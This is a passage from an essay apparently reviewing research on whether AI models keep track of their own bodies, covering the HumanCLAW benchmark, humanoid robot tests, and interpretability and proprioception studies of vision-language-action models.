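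Recognising a reflected block is still easier than recognising a reflected self, since the robot can see the real block beside its image. *MirrorBench* is harder because the mark is on a part of the body that the model can see only in the mirror. A model that handles objects well may also not keep track of its limbs. *HumanCLAW* (2026) tested nine models that steered a simulated human body and found that none perceived its own body, and that their legs and feet collided with things most often. Giving Astra the level 2 prompt from *MirrorBench* would be an easy way to find out whether a newer model still reaches for the reflection.

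## Can it keep track of its body and foresee what its actions will do?

People can't see a chair while they are sitting down on it. They walk up to it, turn round, step back until the seat touches their legs and then bend their knees. While stepping back, they rely on an estimate of where the seat is relative to their hips, which they update with every step. They also have to predict where their hips will land before they commit to sitting, because feedback that arrives halfway down comes too late.

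Engineers often write such an estimate as a prediction plus a correction:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = f(\hat{x}_t, u_t) + K\,\bigl[\,y_{t+1} - h(f(\hat{x}_t, u_t))\,\bigr]$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the current estimate of the body's position and $u_t$ is the command. The function $f$ predicts where the command will take the body, as the forward model does in Gallagher's account, and $h$ predicts what the sensors will register there. If the actual reading $y_{t+1}$ differs from that prediction, the system shifts its estimate by an amount that depends on $K$. Someone backing towards a chair gets no reading of the distance to the seat, so they have only the prediction, and its errors add up.

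A frozen language model has no component built for this calculation, so it would have to do something equivalent using the pictures and its own recent commands in its input.

### Separating decisions from motor skill

When a robot misses a chair, the language model may have chosen the wrong movement, or the motors may have carried out the right one badly. *HumanCLAW*, which researchers at Meta and several universities released in August 2026, separates these two kinds of failure. A frozen vision-language model controls a simulated human body, and each cycle covers half a second:

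1. The model receives its instruction, the current picture from the body's own viewpoint and a text record of its recent steps.
2. It lists the objects it can see and their rough distances, states what it is trying to do over the next few seconds, and picks one of eight movements. Most come with numbers, such as an angle to turn or a distance to step back.
3. For some movements, a second, shorter prompt checks the choice and can replace it.
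4. A separate network turns the choice into half a second of full-body motion.
5. A physics simulator works out what happens and returns the next picture.

The researchers call the simulation "half-physics". Walls block the body and furniture moves when the body hits it, but the body can't lose its balance. On average, the motion network walked the body 97% of the commanded distance and turned it 99% of the commanded angle, though on stairs it reached only 74% to 79% of the commanded step height. So when the body ends up in the wrong place on a flat floor, the cause is nearly always the language model's choices.

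The benchmark has 1,218 episodes in 41 simulated houses. In each one, the model has up to 100 steps to find an object and go to it "with zero distance". In the 597 episodes with a bed, couch or toilet, it must also sit on the object within those steps. The other episodes, which involve chairs, potted plants and televisions, end when the model reaches the object.

An object counts as found once it fills at least 100 pixels of the picture and the model mentions it. To reach it, the model has to bring the body within 20 cm and decide to stop. To sit on it, the model has to stop with the hips touching it. The table shows six of the nine models.

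| Model | Found the object | Came within 20 cm | Came within 20 cm and stopped | Sat on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 64.9% | 44.7% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.1% | 35.6% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 58.5% | 23.6% | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 27.7% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 51.0% | 34.8% | 20.9% | 0.2% |
| Claude 4.8 | 32.6% | 13.5% | 8.6% | 1.5% |

Even Gemini 3.1, the best model, fell from 64.9% to 42.4% and then to 16.8%. The last figure covers only the 597 sitting episodes, so part of the second drop could come from the change in episodes. The counts pooled across all nine models avoid this problem because they cover only sitting episodes. The models reached the seat in 726 episodes and then failed to sit on it in 513 of them, or 71%.

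The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.5's main problem was failing to stop on arrival. It got close enough to succeed about twice as often as it stopped there. Gemini 3.1 nearly always stopped when it arrived, but it often stopped short. Counting any stop within a metre as a success would have raised Gemini 3.1's rate from 42.4% to 52.5%, and GPT-5.5's by less than two points.

### Where the episodes went wrong

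The researchers replayed the failed episodes and used fixed rules to assign each a single cause. Across the nine models, 68% of the episodes in which the model found the object (3,706 of 5,473) ended without the model reaching it. Under these rules, 34% of these failures occurred because the model misjudged its body's state. This includes 20% in which the body had arrived but the model never stopped, and 14% in which the body was stuck against something while the model kept ordering it to move. In another 30%, the model stopped and declared that it had arrived when it was still too far away. Only 9% were failures of vision, in which the model claimed to see an object that had left the picture.

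Errors in controlling the body made up an even larger share of sitting failures. In 81% of them, the model tried to sit but put the body in the wrong place. It lowered the hips onto nothing in 58% of all sitting failures, sat on the floor or the wrong object in 14%, and sat on the right object but then shifted off it in 9%. In the remaining 19%, it stood in front of the seat and never tried to sit.

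The rules classify behaviour, so they can't establish the lack of awareness implied by names such as "unaware jammed". A body counts as jammed if it moves less than 10 cm per step for at least eight movement commands in a row. A model might detect an obstacle and keep pushing, as people do with a stiff door. The instruction may also explain the 20% that arrived without stopping. It asked for zero distance, so a model that was 15 cm away and took another step was doing what it had been told.

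The sitting failures are harder to explain away, because nothing in the instruction would lead a model to sit where there is no seat. A model that does so has a wrong estimate of the seat's position, or none.

### Collisions by body part

The body touched something other than the floor in 35% to 51% of steps, depending on the model. The table gives the range across the nine models for each part of the body.

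| Body part | Share of steps with a collision |
|---|---|
| Legs and feet | 28–45% |
| Arms and hands | 20–35% |
| Torso | 11–23% |
| Head | 3–7% |

The researchers compare the models to ghosts that know a good deal about the house but don't know they have legs. In one episode, the body's arm knocked over a chair that had been in plain view a few frames earlier, and the model didn't register the contact. In another, the model kept walking the body's legs into an obstacle that stayed visible straight ahead.

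The order of the body parts is weaker evidence, because most furniture is low and anyone who bumps into things will mostly do it with their legs. A low collision rate isn't necessarily a sign of care, either. Qwen 3.5 27B had the lowest rate of the nine, but its episodes lasted only 38 steps on average and it never managed to sit. Scores from people steering the same body with the same eight commands would show how many of the collisions were avoidable.

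### What happens without the check

The short prompt that checks a movement makes a surprisingly large difference. It checks whether the path is clear before the model walks forward, and whether the body has arrived before the model stops. Before a turn to sit, it checks whether the body is right up against the seat and whether the seat will be directly behind it after the turn.

When the researchers removed this check in a 100-episode test, Gemma 4 31B still found the object in 51% of episodes, compared with 58% before, but it reached the object in only 2%, down from 27%. Sitting fell from 18.9% to zero. Episodes also shortened from 79 steps to 48, which suggests that the model often stopped because it wrongly judged the task complete.

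The check gives the model the same picture as the main prompt, with no extra sensor data and without the long text history. The researchers added it because the model judged distance less accurately as the history grew, and began to claim progress it hadn't made. So the picture already contained much of the information the model needed to avoid wrongly reporting that it had arrived, and the model could extract it when asked a narrow question.

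A longer memory didn't solve the problem. The model reached the object in 11% of episodes with no text history, but it did no better with 20, 50 or 100 past steps than with ten. Giving it ten past pictures lowered its success rate to 13%. The prompt also never has the model check a backward step, because the camera faces forwards and can't show what is behind the body.

### A missing self-model or a missing input

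*HumanCLAW* concludes that these models lack *embodied self-awareness*, which it defines as the ability to keep an up-to-date estimate of one's own body, its relation to the scene and the physical results of one's recent actions. The definition doesn't require subjective experience. The estimate it describes is close to $\hat{x}$ in the formula above.

The researchers also raise the best objection to their own conclusion, which is that the models had no proprioception and received no signal when the body touched something. They concede that such a signal "could be the missing input rather than a missing faculty". A person with no feeling in their legs would also bump into furniture, but we wouldn't conclude that they had no idea of their own body.

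The system did have this information, but it sent it elsewhere. In the paper's notation,

$$\langle s_t, c_t \rangle = H(p, o_t, h_t), \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{fut}}_t = G(x_t, s_t, c_t)$$

$H$, the language model together with its prompts, chooses a movement $s_t$ and its numerical parameters $c_t$ from the instruction $p$, the picture $o_t$ and the text history $h_t$. $G$, the network that produces the future motion $\hat{x}^{\text{fut}}_t$, also receives the body's current pose, $x_t$. The language model therefore decided when to bend the knees without receiving the pose.

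This explains collisions involving the arms better than it explains other errors. The model only chose to walk, and the motion network decided how the arms would swing, so the model could locate an arm only when it was in the picture.

The objection is weaker for the body's position, because a model could have estimated that from its own commands. If the seat is 40 cm behind the body after the turn, commands to step back 40 cm would move the body about 39 cm on average, which is accurate enough for sitting on a couch. But the model had to estimate the distance to the seat from a picture taken before it turned. Some failures that look like poor body tracking may therefore have started as poor distance estimates.

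Gemma 4 did far better with the check even though it had no new sensor, which is further evidence that missing input doesn't explain every failure. In the formula's terms, I think the model had $y$ but failed to use it.

The most direct test is to supply the missing information and see what improves, as Berman and colleagues did with their four-legged robot. The best of the several aids they tried was a "compass", a line of text giving the robot's heading in degrees, which raised the scores of every configuration they tested. They concluded that the main bottleneck was keeping track of where the robot was.

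The result partly supports the objection. A model could have worked out a rough heading by adding up the turns it had ordered, but the compass did that sum for it. The improvement therefore shows that the models could use an estimate of the body's state when software maintained it, but not that they could maintain one themselves.

Showing the models a view of the robot from behind had a more uneven effect. It raised Claude Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 5.8, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6. The gains came mostly on tasks that required the model to track its position over time. The older models didn't benefit, which suggests that missing input was not the whole problem.

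One of their trials with a real robot shows that a model can see an obstacle and still fail to account for the robot's body. Opus 4.6 was steering with a crosshair drawn in the centre of the camera image. It noticed a small trash can to the left of the crosshair and concluded that it was safe to proceed, without allowing for the robot's width. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot.

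Later models also depend on this kind of help. In October 2026, the simulation platform RoboColiseum tested four of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and removed parts of the control system one at a time. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report on the results, one part showed the model how far each movement had deviated from the command. Without it, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. The fall in success might be noise if there were few runs, but the doubling of decisions is less likely to be. Apparently the robot could still recover from bad movements, but much more slowly.

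The same tests suggest that information about the body isn't always enough. Without a description of the gripper's shape, the robot kept retrying different hand positions. But GPT-6 Astra still couldn't pick up a bowl with a more complex hand, even when given extra measurements of that hand's fingers and palm.

### Predicting a movement before making it

Most of these tests let a model correct its mistakes as it goes, so it can do fairly well by reacting to each new picture. To test prediction alone, Berman and colleagues took away the camera. They gave the model a map of an L-shaped hallway and asked for the whole list of commands in advance. Models generally struggled at first, but all improved after practice runs. Mythos Preview did well after a single example.

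So a frozen model can learn something from a transcript about how its commands move a robot. How much it learns is less clear, because the practice runs used the same hallway as the test. A model could adjust a list of commands that had taken the robot slightly too far left, without learning anything that would help in another hallway. Testing it on a new map, or with a robot that has a different stride, would show whether it had learned more than that adjustment.

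Another task tested whether a model could compare the result of an action with what it intended. The robot stopped partway through a turn, and the model had to notice this from the next picture and order the rest of the turn. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6. But when invisible walls blocked the robot's way, Opus 4.7 scored 3%, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6. Both tasks involve a failed prediction, so it's odd that one score rose while the other fell, though the wall scores are so low that the drop may not mean much.

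Predicting the movement of individual joints is harder still. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every few seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model was working. Even then, no model got a collapsed humanoid to stand. Several models did better by writing a Python program that kept the four-legged robot balanced for almost two seconds. The model has to write the right response to a wobble into such a program before the wobble happens, so some of the foresight is in the code rather than in the model's step-by-step choices.

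### Newer models and a humanoid

The models in *HumanCLAW* are already out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines many robot benchmarks into one index, estimates that relative capabilities rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of systems designed for robots.

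The closest newer test to *HumanCLAW* is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It gives models a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model writes and runs code to control the robot. The model gets five practice episodes per task and can keep only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts.

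GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes.

The *HumanCLAW* models couldn't stop in the right place or keep their legs clear of objects, and walking to a goal without disturbing a package requires roughly the same skills. Better models may explain the difference, but so may changes in the test, since the newer one allowed practice, notes and code and used different rooms and goals. Running GPT-6.2 Astra on *HumanCLAW* would show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

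Across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no robot finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Both tasks involve reaching into a machine, where the robot's arm can hide what its hand is doing, so poor tracking of the arm may be one cause. Trouble gripping plates or soft cloth may be another. Artificial Analysis scores each episode by how much of the task the robot completed, so we can't use the scores to distinguish between these causes.

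Even the successes don't settle the missing-input question. To press the right piano key, some part of the system needs a good estimate of where the finger is. If the language model's code could read the joint angles, it could compute that estimate with a few lines of standard geometry. The language model would then be using a body model it had written into a program, much as an engineer would. If it had only the camera, the same success would be stronger evidence that the language model itself could keep track of the hand.

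Tests on real robots show similarly fast progress. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models controlled a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The average success rate was 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Some tasks require foreseeing an indirect effect, such as tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl or pulling a towel to bring a toy within reach. Human annotators marked collisions and failed grasps in the recordings, so XDOF could check whether errors involving the robot's own arms fell as quickly as the overall failure rate.

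A language model can act sensibly through a body without keeping track of everything itself, when other software remembers where things are and reports what each movement did. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected GPT Astra to a real G1 robot through a set of ready-made skills and a memory of places the robot had seen. Each skill reported whether it had worked. In a kitchen new to the system, the robot cleared up cartons and coffee bags, and used stored images to find medicine that was out of view. These results are demonstrations, not measured success rates.

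## Does training on robot actions change what the model encodes?

The frozen models that lowered a body onto empty air had never been trained on that body's movements, so all their information about it came from their input. Training on robot data changes the weights of a vision-language-action model (VLA), and those weights could come to encode how a particular arm moves. Researchers have begun to look for such changes inside the networks. They have also withheld information about the body to see how much worse the robot performs.

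### From pictures and text to movements

Training a VLA starts with demonstrations. Usually a person steers the robot through a task while software records the camera images, the robot's position and the commands. Each recording is paired with an instruction, such as "place penguin in basket". The network learns to reproduce the next short run of movements from the instruction and the images at one moment. Because it learns by imitation, it never tries out movements to see what will happen, a kind of exploration that developmental roboticists consider necessary for a self.

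The network also needs a way to output movements. Language models read and write text in small units called tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, in which engineers reassign tokens the original model rarely used, so that each stands for a piece of movement. The network then predicts the next action token just as it used to predict the next word, and software decodes the tokens into commands.

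The other method adds a separate network for movement, often called an action expert. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compare two VLAs of this kind, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from Nvidia. In both, the vision-language model (VLM) processes the pictures and the instruction, and the expert turns the result into movement. The expert learns by a technique called flow matching. Let $x_1$ be a run of movements from a demonstration and $x_0$ random noise of the same size. Training mixes the two in a random proportion $t$ and has the expert predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration:

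$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \bigl\| v_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (x_1 - x_0) \bigr\|^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the expert's prediction and $o$ is the information the VLM passes to it about the pictures and the instruction. To act, the expert starts from pure noise and follows its predictions for a few steps until it has a usable movement.

Engineers also choose which weights to train. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updated all of π0.5's weights. Häon and colleagues had little data from their own robot, so they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and does not change the original weights. In a VLA with a separate expert, much of what the system learns about its arm could end up in the expert, leaving the part that handles language mostly unchanged.

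### Reading a neuron by the words it promotes

Häon and colleagues compared a VLA called π0 with PaliGemma, the VLM it was built from. They studied the feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of such networks. The output of one of these layers is a weighted sum:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

The number $f_i(x)$ is how active neuron $i$ is for the current input, and $w_i$ is the fixed pattern that this neuron adds to the network's running state. This pattern has the same format as the state from which the network picks its output, so the researchers could calculate which tokens each neuron makes more likely. One neuron in π0 promoted "tough", "strength" and "toughest". Another, in the last layer, promoted "javier", "jorge" and "alberto", names that are probably of little use for controlling a robot arm.

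Häon and colleagues drew ten random neurons from each of the 18 layers in both models. They counted a neuron as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern, and the two models had similar shares of interpretable neurons. Action tokens had spread into every layer of the VLA and were most common in the last. Even so, they estimated that less than 25% of neurons had been rewired for action, and many of the rest still represented recognisable concepts.

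They also compared a version of π0 before and after fine-tuning on data from one standard type of robot arm. Almost all the biggest changes involved action tokens. The fine-tuned model shifted towards the tokens that this arm's tasks required and away from others, while words common in the instructions became only about 1.2 times as frequent. So adapting the model to one robot mostly changed its repertoire of movements and had little effect on its concepts.

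This method shows what a neuron adds when it is active, but not what activates it. A neuron could still promote "strong" after training had changed which pictures activate it. Some concepts, such as a list of Spanish first names, may also have survived merely because training a network to move an arm does little to erase them.

### Making the arm faster or slower

To test whether the surviving concepts affect the robot's behavior, Häon and colleagues held the activity of selected neurons at a high value while the model ran. In simulation, they used OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, on ten long tasks. Raising neurons that promote words like "fast" made the robot's hand move on average 28% farther than raising "slow" neurons did. The effect ranged from almost nothing in one configuration to 149% in another.

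The results with a real arm were more mixed. In one task, the robot put a toy penguin in a basket after training on demonstrations that lifted it to various heights. The instructions never mentioned height. Raising "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, but raising "high" neurons made little difference. In the other task, demonstrators had moved a toy seal at different speeds. Raising "slow" neurons shortened the model's proposed movements, while raising "fast" neurons again had little effect. The arm executed only the unaltered movements in this task, so that the researchers could compare every version at the same moment. Raising randomly chosen neurons changed little in either task.

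The simulation and the penguin task are causal evidence that a concept from text can affect how an arm moves. Nobody labelled the action tokens as fast or slow, so the network must have connected the words with the movements during training.

But "slow" describes a movement, whoever makes it. A network could link the word to small displacements without representing the arm as its own, or even as an arm. Häon and colleagues didn't look for neurons that promote "gripper", "robot" or "me". Both PaliGemma and π0 are available, so it would be easy to count such neurons before and after action training, then silence them and see whether the robot misjudges its reach. Finding none wouldn't rule out a representation of the robot's body, because many neurons may jointly represent the length of a forearm, and no single word stands for it. The researchers acknowledge that their method handles such distributed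 concepts less well than alternatives that need more data.

### Movements tied to places

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) intervened more drastically. They recorded a VLA's internal activity during one task, then wrote that activity into the network while the VLA was processing a different scene and instruction. If the activity represented a goal such as "pick up the cup", the robot should look for the cup in the new scene. If it represented a path, the robot should repeat the old movement regardless of what was there.

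With π0.5, the robot followed the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In tests with a real arm, the researchers moved the target block 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on air or another block. Grant and colleagues conclude that the activity encodes a movement programme tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace.

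This is less surprising given that the injected activity replaced the activity in two late layers of π0.5's action expert, where the movement may be nearly complete. Activity from earlier layers might carry more information about the goal. The effect was also much weaker in two other VLAs, with rates of 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5. The measure is based on which of the two tasks the output resembles more, so a rate near 50% means that the output resembled the injected task hardly more often than the other.

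The coordinates would matter for self-representation if they were measured from the robot's own base, since that would be a rudimentary way of locating things relative to a body. But if the arm is bolted to a table, a position relative to the base is also a position relative to the table, and training would not require the network to distinguish them. Researchers could separate the two by moving the base 10 cm along the table and leaving the objects where they are. Only a path relative to the base would then shift with the robot.

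### When information about the joints helps

Most VLAs receive proprioceptive readings, so they don't have to estimate the arm's position from images alone. π0.5 turns each reading into a text token and adds it to the instruction. Other models convert the readings into the VLM's internal format without turning them into text first, or send them straight to the action expert.

Zhao and colleagues tested five designs in the same model, π0.5, with the same training data and simulated kitchen tasks. The body state was 16 numbers describing the position and orientation of the robot's hand and wheeled base, and its two gripper joints. Without these numbers, the model still succeeded in 54.6% of attempts at 45 short tasks, presumably because its three cameras often showed the arm. Adding the current body state raised the success rate by 1.1 to 3.1 percentage points. Only the largest gain, from the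 text design, was clearly more than noise.

The last few positions were more useful than the current one alone. The table gives success rates for designs that can use either. Each of the 20 longer tasks combines two or three steps.

| Where the body state goes | 45 short tasks, current state | 20 longer tasks, current state | 20 longer tasks, last eight states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 54.6% | 28.4% | – |
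| Into the VLM | 56.8% | 34.4% | 33.8% |
| Straight into the action expert | 55.7% | 28.2% | 39.0% |
| Into a separate network for body state | 57.6% | 25.8% | 28.0% |
| Into the expert's layers, as an adjustment | 57.6% | 27.8% | 32.2% |

Giving the action expert a history of eight states instead of only the current one raised success on the longer tasks from 28.2% to 39.0%. The extra input might have helped by giving the network more capacity, so Zhao and colleagues trained a version that received the current state eight times. It reached only 30.8%, so most of the gain must come from information about how the body had just been moving, which the current state alone can't provide. Much longer histories of up to 96 states tended to reduce performance, especially on tasks with knobs and switches.

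They also checked how the trained network used this information. For 180 moments from the short tasks, they calculated the movement with the body state present, $a_{\text{on}}$, and with it blanked out, $a_{\text{off}}$. They then compared the difference with the correction that would have been needed to match the demonstrator's movement, $a^{*}$:

$$\text{alignment} = \cos\bigl(a_{\text{on}} - a_{\text{off}},\; a^{*} - a_{\text{off}}\bigr)$$

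An alignment of 1 would mean that the body state pushed the movement in exactly the right direction, and 0 would mean that its push was unrelated to the needed correction. In the design that feeds the action expert directly, the alignment was 0.08 with one state and 0.27 with eight. The network uses the information, but the push is fairly weak and often in the wrong direction.

These results are limited evidence that the network models its body. The network can also use the position of the wheeled base to work out where it is in the kitchen, and recent movements to work out which stage of the task it has reached. A robot could benefit from both without representing how its arm is put together. When the longer tasks were repeated with joint angles in place of the hand's position, the pattern was similar, but the gain from movement history was smaller. Most of the comparisons come from a single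 training run, and all of them come from simulation.

In another controlled comparison, giving the model the robot's current body state often didn't improve performance. In *Think Proprioceptively*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored models by the average number of tasks they completed in a chain of five. The score was 4.44 both without body state and when only the action expert received it. Converting the state values into the VLM's format through a small learned network lowered the score to 4.15. Using tokens from the VLM's existing vocabulary instead raised it to 4.48, but the gain was only 0.01 in a separate ablation in the same paper.

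Wang and colleagues improved results slightly by using proprioception to help select which parts of the image the model processes. Their system keeps about 12% of image patches, some selected using the instruction and others using the body state, and it averaged 4.52 tasks. In the examples they show, the instruction picked out objects and targets, while the body state picked out the gripper and whatever it was about to touch. To select the gripper this way, the network has to match the body-state readings for the gripper to its location in the image. The rubber hand illusion relies on a similar match in people between felt and seen position.

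That makes it one of the more suggestive findings about body ownership in a VLA, although the match could be narrow. With a fixed camera and one arm, the network can learn that certain numbers go with a certain part of the image without representing the arm there as its own. A harder test would add a second, identical arm in a different pose, so that the network would have to match the numbers to the correct arm by its pose.

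Proprioception can also do harm when a model relies on it as a shortcut. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which body state dominated vision, so a robot could continue to the end of a task despite visible failure. Suppose a gripper closes beside a cup. The arm is still in the position that normally precedes lifting, so the robot lifts, moves its empty gripper to the shelf and opens it. Another 2026 study they cite, by Lu and colleagues, found that body state can hinder visual learning around transitions between phases of a movement. Unlike *HumanCLAW*'s models, a VLA can have precise information about its body, but it can still fail by relying on that information too much.

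### Predicting the next sensation

If a self-representation is partly an ability to foresee the results of one's own actions, training a VLA to predict its future sensory inputs should help build one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *MLA* with a model that receives camera images, the 3D positions of points in the scene and readings from touch sensors on its gripper. After the usual training on movements, they trained it to predict all three at the next important moment, such as when the movement changes, but it doesn't predict its joint angles.

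The researchers tested the predictions on two real tasks, pressing a stamp onto paper and placing an egg on bread. Leaving out any one of the three predictions lowered the success rate. The model succeeded 70% of the time when it predicted the next important moment, compared with 64% when it predicted the very next moment. If these tests used the same 15 attempts per task as the main experiments, that gap is only about two attempts. Each version with one prediction removed still had the other two, so we can't tell from these results how well the same model would do with none.

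The complete model beat π0 by an average of 12 points across six real tasks. But it also had touch sensors and 3D points, which π0 lacked, and Liu and colleagues found that these inputs helped too, so the gap can't be attributed to prediction alone.

The predictions also differ from those of the forward model in Gallagher's account, which depend on the motor command. Liu and colleagues' model produces a movement and a prediction together from the same input. It learns what usually comes next in a successful demonstration, which may be quite different from what would happen if the arm moved left instead. The system makes these predictions only during training. When it controls the robot afterward, it has no prediction to compare with its sensor readings, so it can't use a mismatch to detect that someone has pushed its arm.

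The researchers could test agency more directly by keeping the prediction running, giving it the command as input, and checking whether the error rises when a person moves the arm.

### Which body is it controlling?

Many VLAs learn from several kinds of robot. Such a network could represent which robot it is controlling, or it could use a common format for all of them and handle their differences only in the last stage of processing.

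Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, treated people as another kind of robot. Volunteers wore head-mounted cameras while doing household tasks, and software tracked their hands in 3D. The researchers converted the motion of each palm and two fingers into the same kind of movement data they had for robot grippers. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on an even mixture of human and robot examples, with no special step to align the two.

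The robot learned things that only the human recordings contained. Its success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%. The robot data included putting eggs into cartons but not sorting them by colour, and with that data alone the robot sorted eggs with 57% accuracy, close to chance. Adding recordings of people sorting eggs raised its accuracy to 78%.

This transfer appeared only when π0.5's earlier training had covered enough different scenes, tasks and robots. To see why, Kareer and colleagues plotted the VLM's internal activity for human and robot examples on a two-dimensional map that places similar patterns close together. The two formed separate groups without the earlier robot training, and the groups overlapped more as that training became more varied.

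So training on more bodies apparently made this part of the network distinguish less between them. If action training built up a representation of "my body, as opposed to yours", we would expect nearly the opposite. The result makes sense as engineering, because a model that represents "a hand closing on an egg" in the same way for a person and a robot can learn from both. The human hands also appear in the head camera's view where the model's own grippers would be, so the model doesn't need to represent any of the hands in these recordings as somebody else's.

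The plot is weak evidence that the distinction has disappeared, however. Reducing thousands of numbers to two can hide differences, and so can averaging the activity over all tokens, which the researchers did first. The system must still produce movements that suit its gripper, so information about which body it has may survive in the action expert or in details that the plot leaves out. A probe trained to tell human from robot examples would be more sensitive, but it could succeed just by detecting skin in the pictures. A better test would compare two robots that look the same but have different arm lengths. None of the experiments described here does this.

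*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, from the Toyota Research Institute, points to a similar division between general and particular knowledge. Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 VLAs on various mixtures of data, including 1,150 hours of recordings from 12 robot setups. Data from other robots helped most when the model trained on it first and then trained only on data from its own robot. Lin and colleagues suggest that the first phase teaches general skills and the second lets the model specialise in one body. But better performance after specialising doesn't show whether the network represents that body or has only narrowed its behaviour to suit it.

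### What happens to language

Action training can also damage what the model already knew. Lin and colleagues report that training only on robot data erodes the VLM's combined knowledge of pictures and language, while mixing in ordinary image-and-text examples preserves it. Robots from the mixed training were much better at unfamiliar tasks and at following instructions, but no better at familiar tasks, so someone who tested only familiar tasks could miss the loss.

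Häon and colleagues' finding that concepts survive training on robot actions seems to conflict with this. The two studies used different models and training data, which may fully explain the conflict. But both findings could also hold for the same network, because the words a neuron promotes can stay the same while the network gets worse at activating that neuron at the right time.

Even when a VLA still encodes the instruction, the instruction may have little effect on its actions. Grant and colleagues could easily read the instruction from the networks' internal activity, yet in four of the five VLAs vision outweighed it whenever the scene alone made the task clear. When they gave one model, OpenVLA-OFT, an empty instruction, its success rate fell only from 99% to 96% on a set of tasks where the objects made the goal clear. On another set, where it needed the instruction to choose a goal,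 its success rate fell from 99% to 12%. A network could likewise encode a robot's joint angles even if that information hardly affects the robot's movements.

Rewording an instruction can make a VLA fail. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), a benchmark that changes one aspect of a task at a time, paraphrased instructions cut the success rate of a two-armed version of π0.5 by 64% on average, and random English words cut it by 91%. Both figures describe a VLA after action training, so they don't show how much of the weakness came from that training.

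Wulff and Cangelosi found π0.5 less sensitive to rewording when they measured single predicted movements instead of whole attempts, possibly because small errors add up over an attempt. Changing "left" to "right" had a strong effect on both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, but naming an object that wasn't there had surprisingly little. The original VLM might have said that the object was missing, but the VLA's action expert can't do that and has to output some movement.

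None of the studies cited here compares a model's description of itself before and after action training, or looks for internal states about itself in both versions. This is partly because a VLA that outputs only movements can't answer "what are you?" But π0.5 also writes the next step of its task in words, and Lin and colleagues' design can produce text too. Researchers could ask such models about their arms, their reach and what they are, and put the same questions to the VLM each came from.

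If a retrained model no longer calls itself a text-based assistant, it may have learned that it has an arm, or the erosion may have made it worse at answering questions. A control model with extra training unrelated to robots would help distinguish these explanations.

### What success rates can't reveal

Most claims about what VLAs have learned rest on how often they complete tasks. *Position* (Chen, Manchester and Chen, 2026) argues that completion rates can't show whether a VLA reasons about the physical world. It divides the information behind an action into a semantic part, which covers what the objects are and what the instruction means, and a physical part, which covers properties such as weight and friction. According to the paper, the field assumes, without testing, that a robot could choose its movements about equally well from the semantic part alone. The paper points out that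 two boxes can look identical but differ greatly in weight, and that pictures and captions don't record what happens when someone lifts them.

A robot could then achieve a high success rate by understanding the physics, or by matching a familiar picture and instruction with a familiar movement. An object that is absent from the robot data may also be familiar from the VLM's original training. Benchmarks contain only tasks that the robot can do, so they can't be used to detect whether action training has destroyed the model's ability to recognise tasks that it can't do. That ability depends partly on self-representation. A chat model that declines to lift a piano because it has no arms is using a description of itself, even if the description comes from its prompt.

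Robot demonstrations include the results of actions, and training on them can change a VLM's weights. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that a VLM's representations can't, in principle, contain physical information because its training data don't include the results of actions. Their claim may hold for a VLM trained only on pictures and text. Learning by imitation is still limited, because demonstrations mostly show what happens when things go well.

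They propose keeping the meaning of a task fixed while varying the physics, so that only a robot that takes the physics into account will change its movements in the right way. Existing tests similarly vary the position of objects. In one that Grant and colleagues cite, π0 and OpenVLA never succeeded after small shifts, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. Those results support the sceptics, at least for these models.

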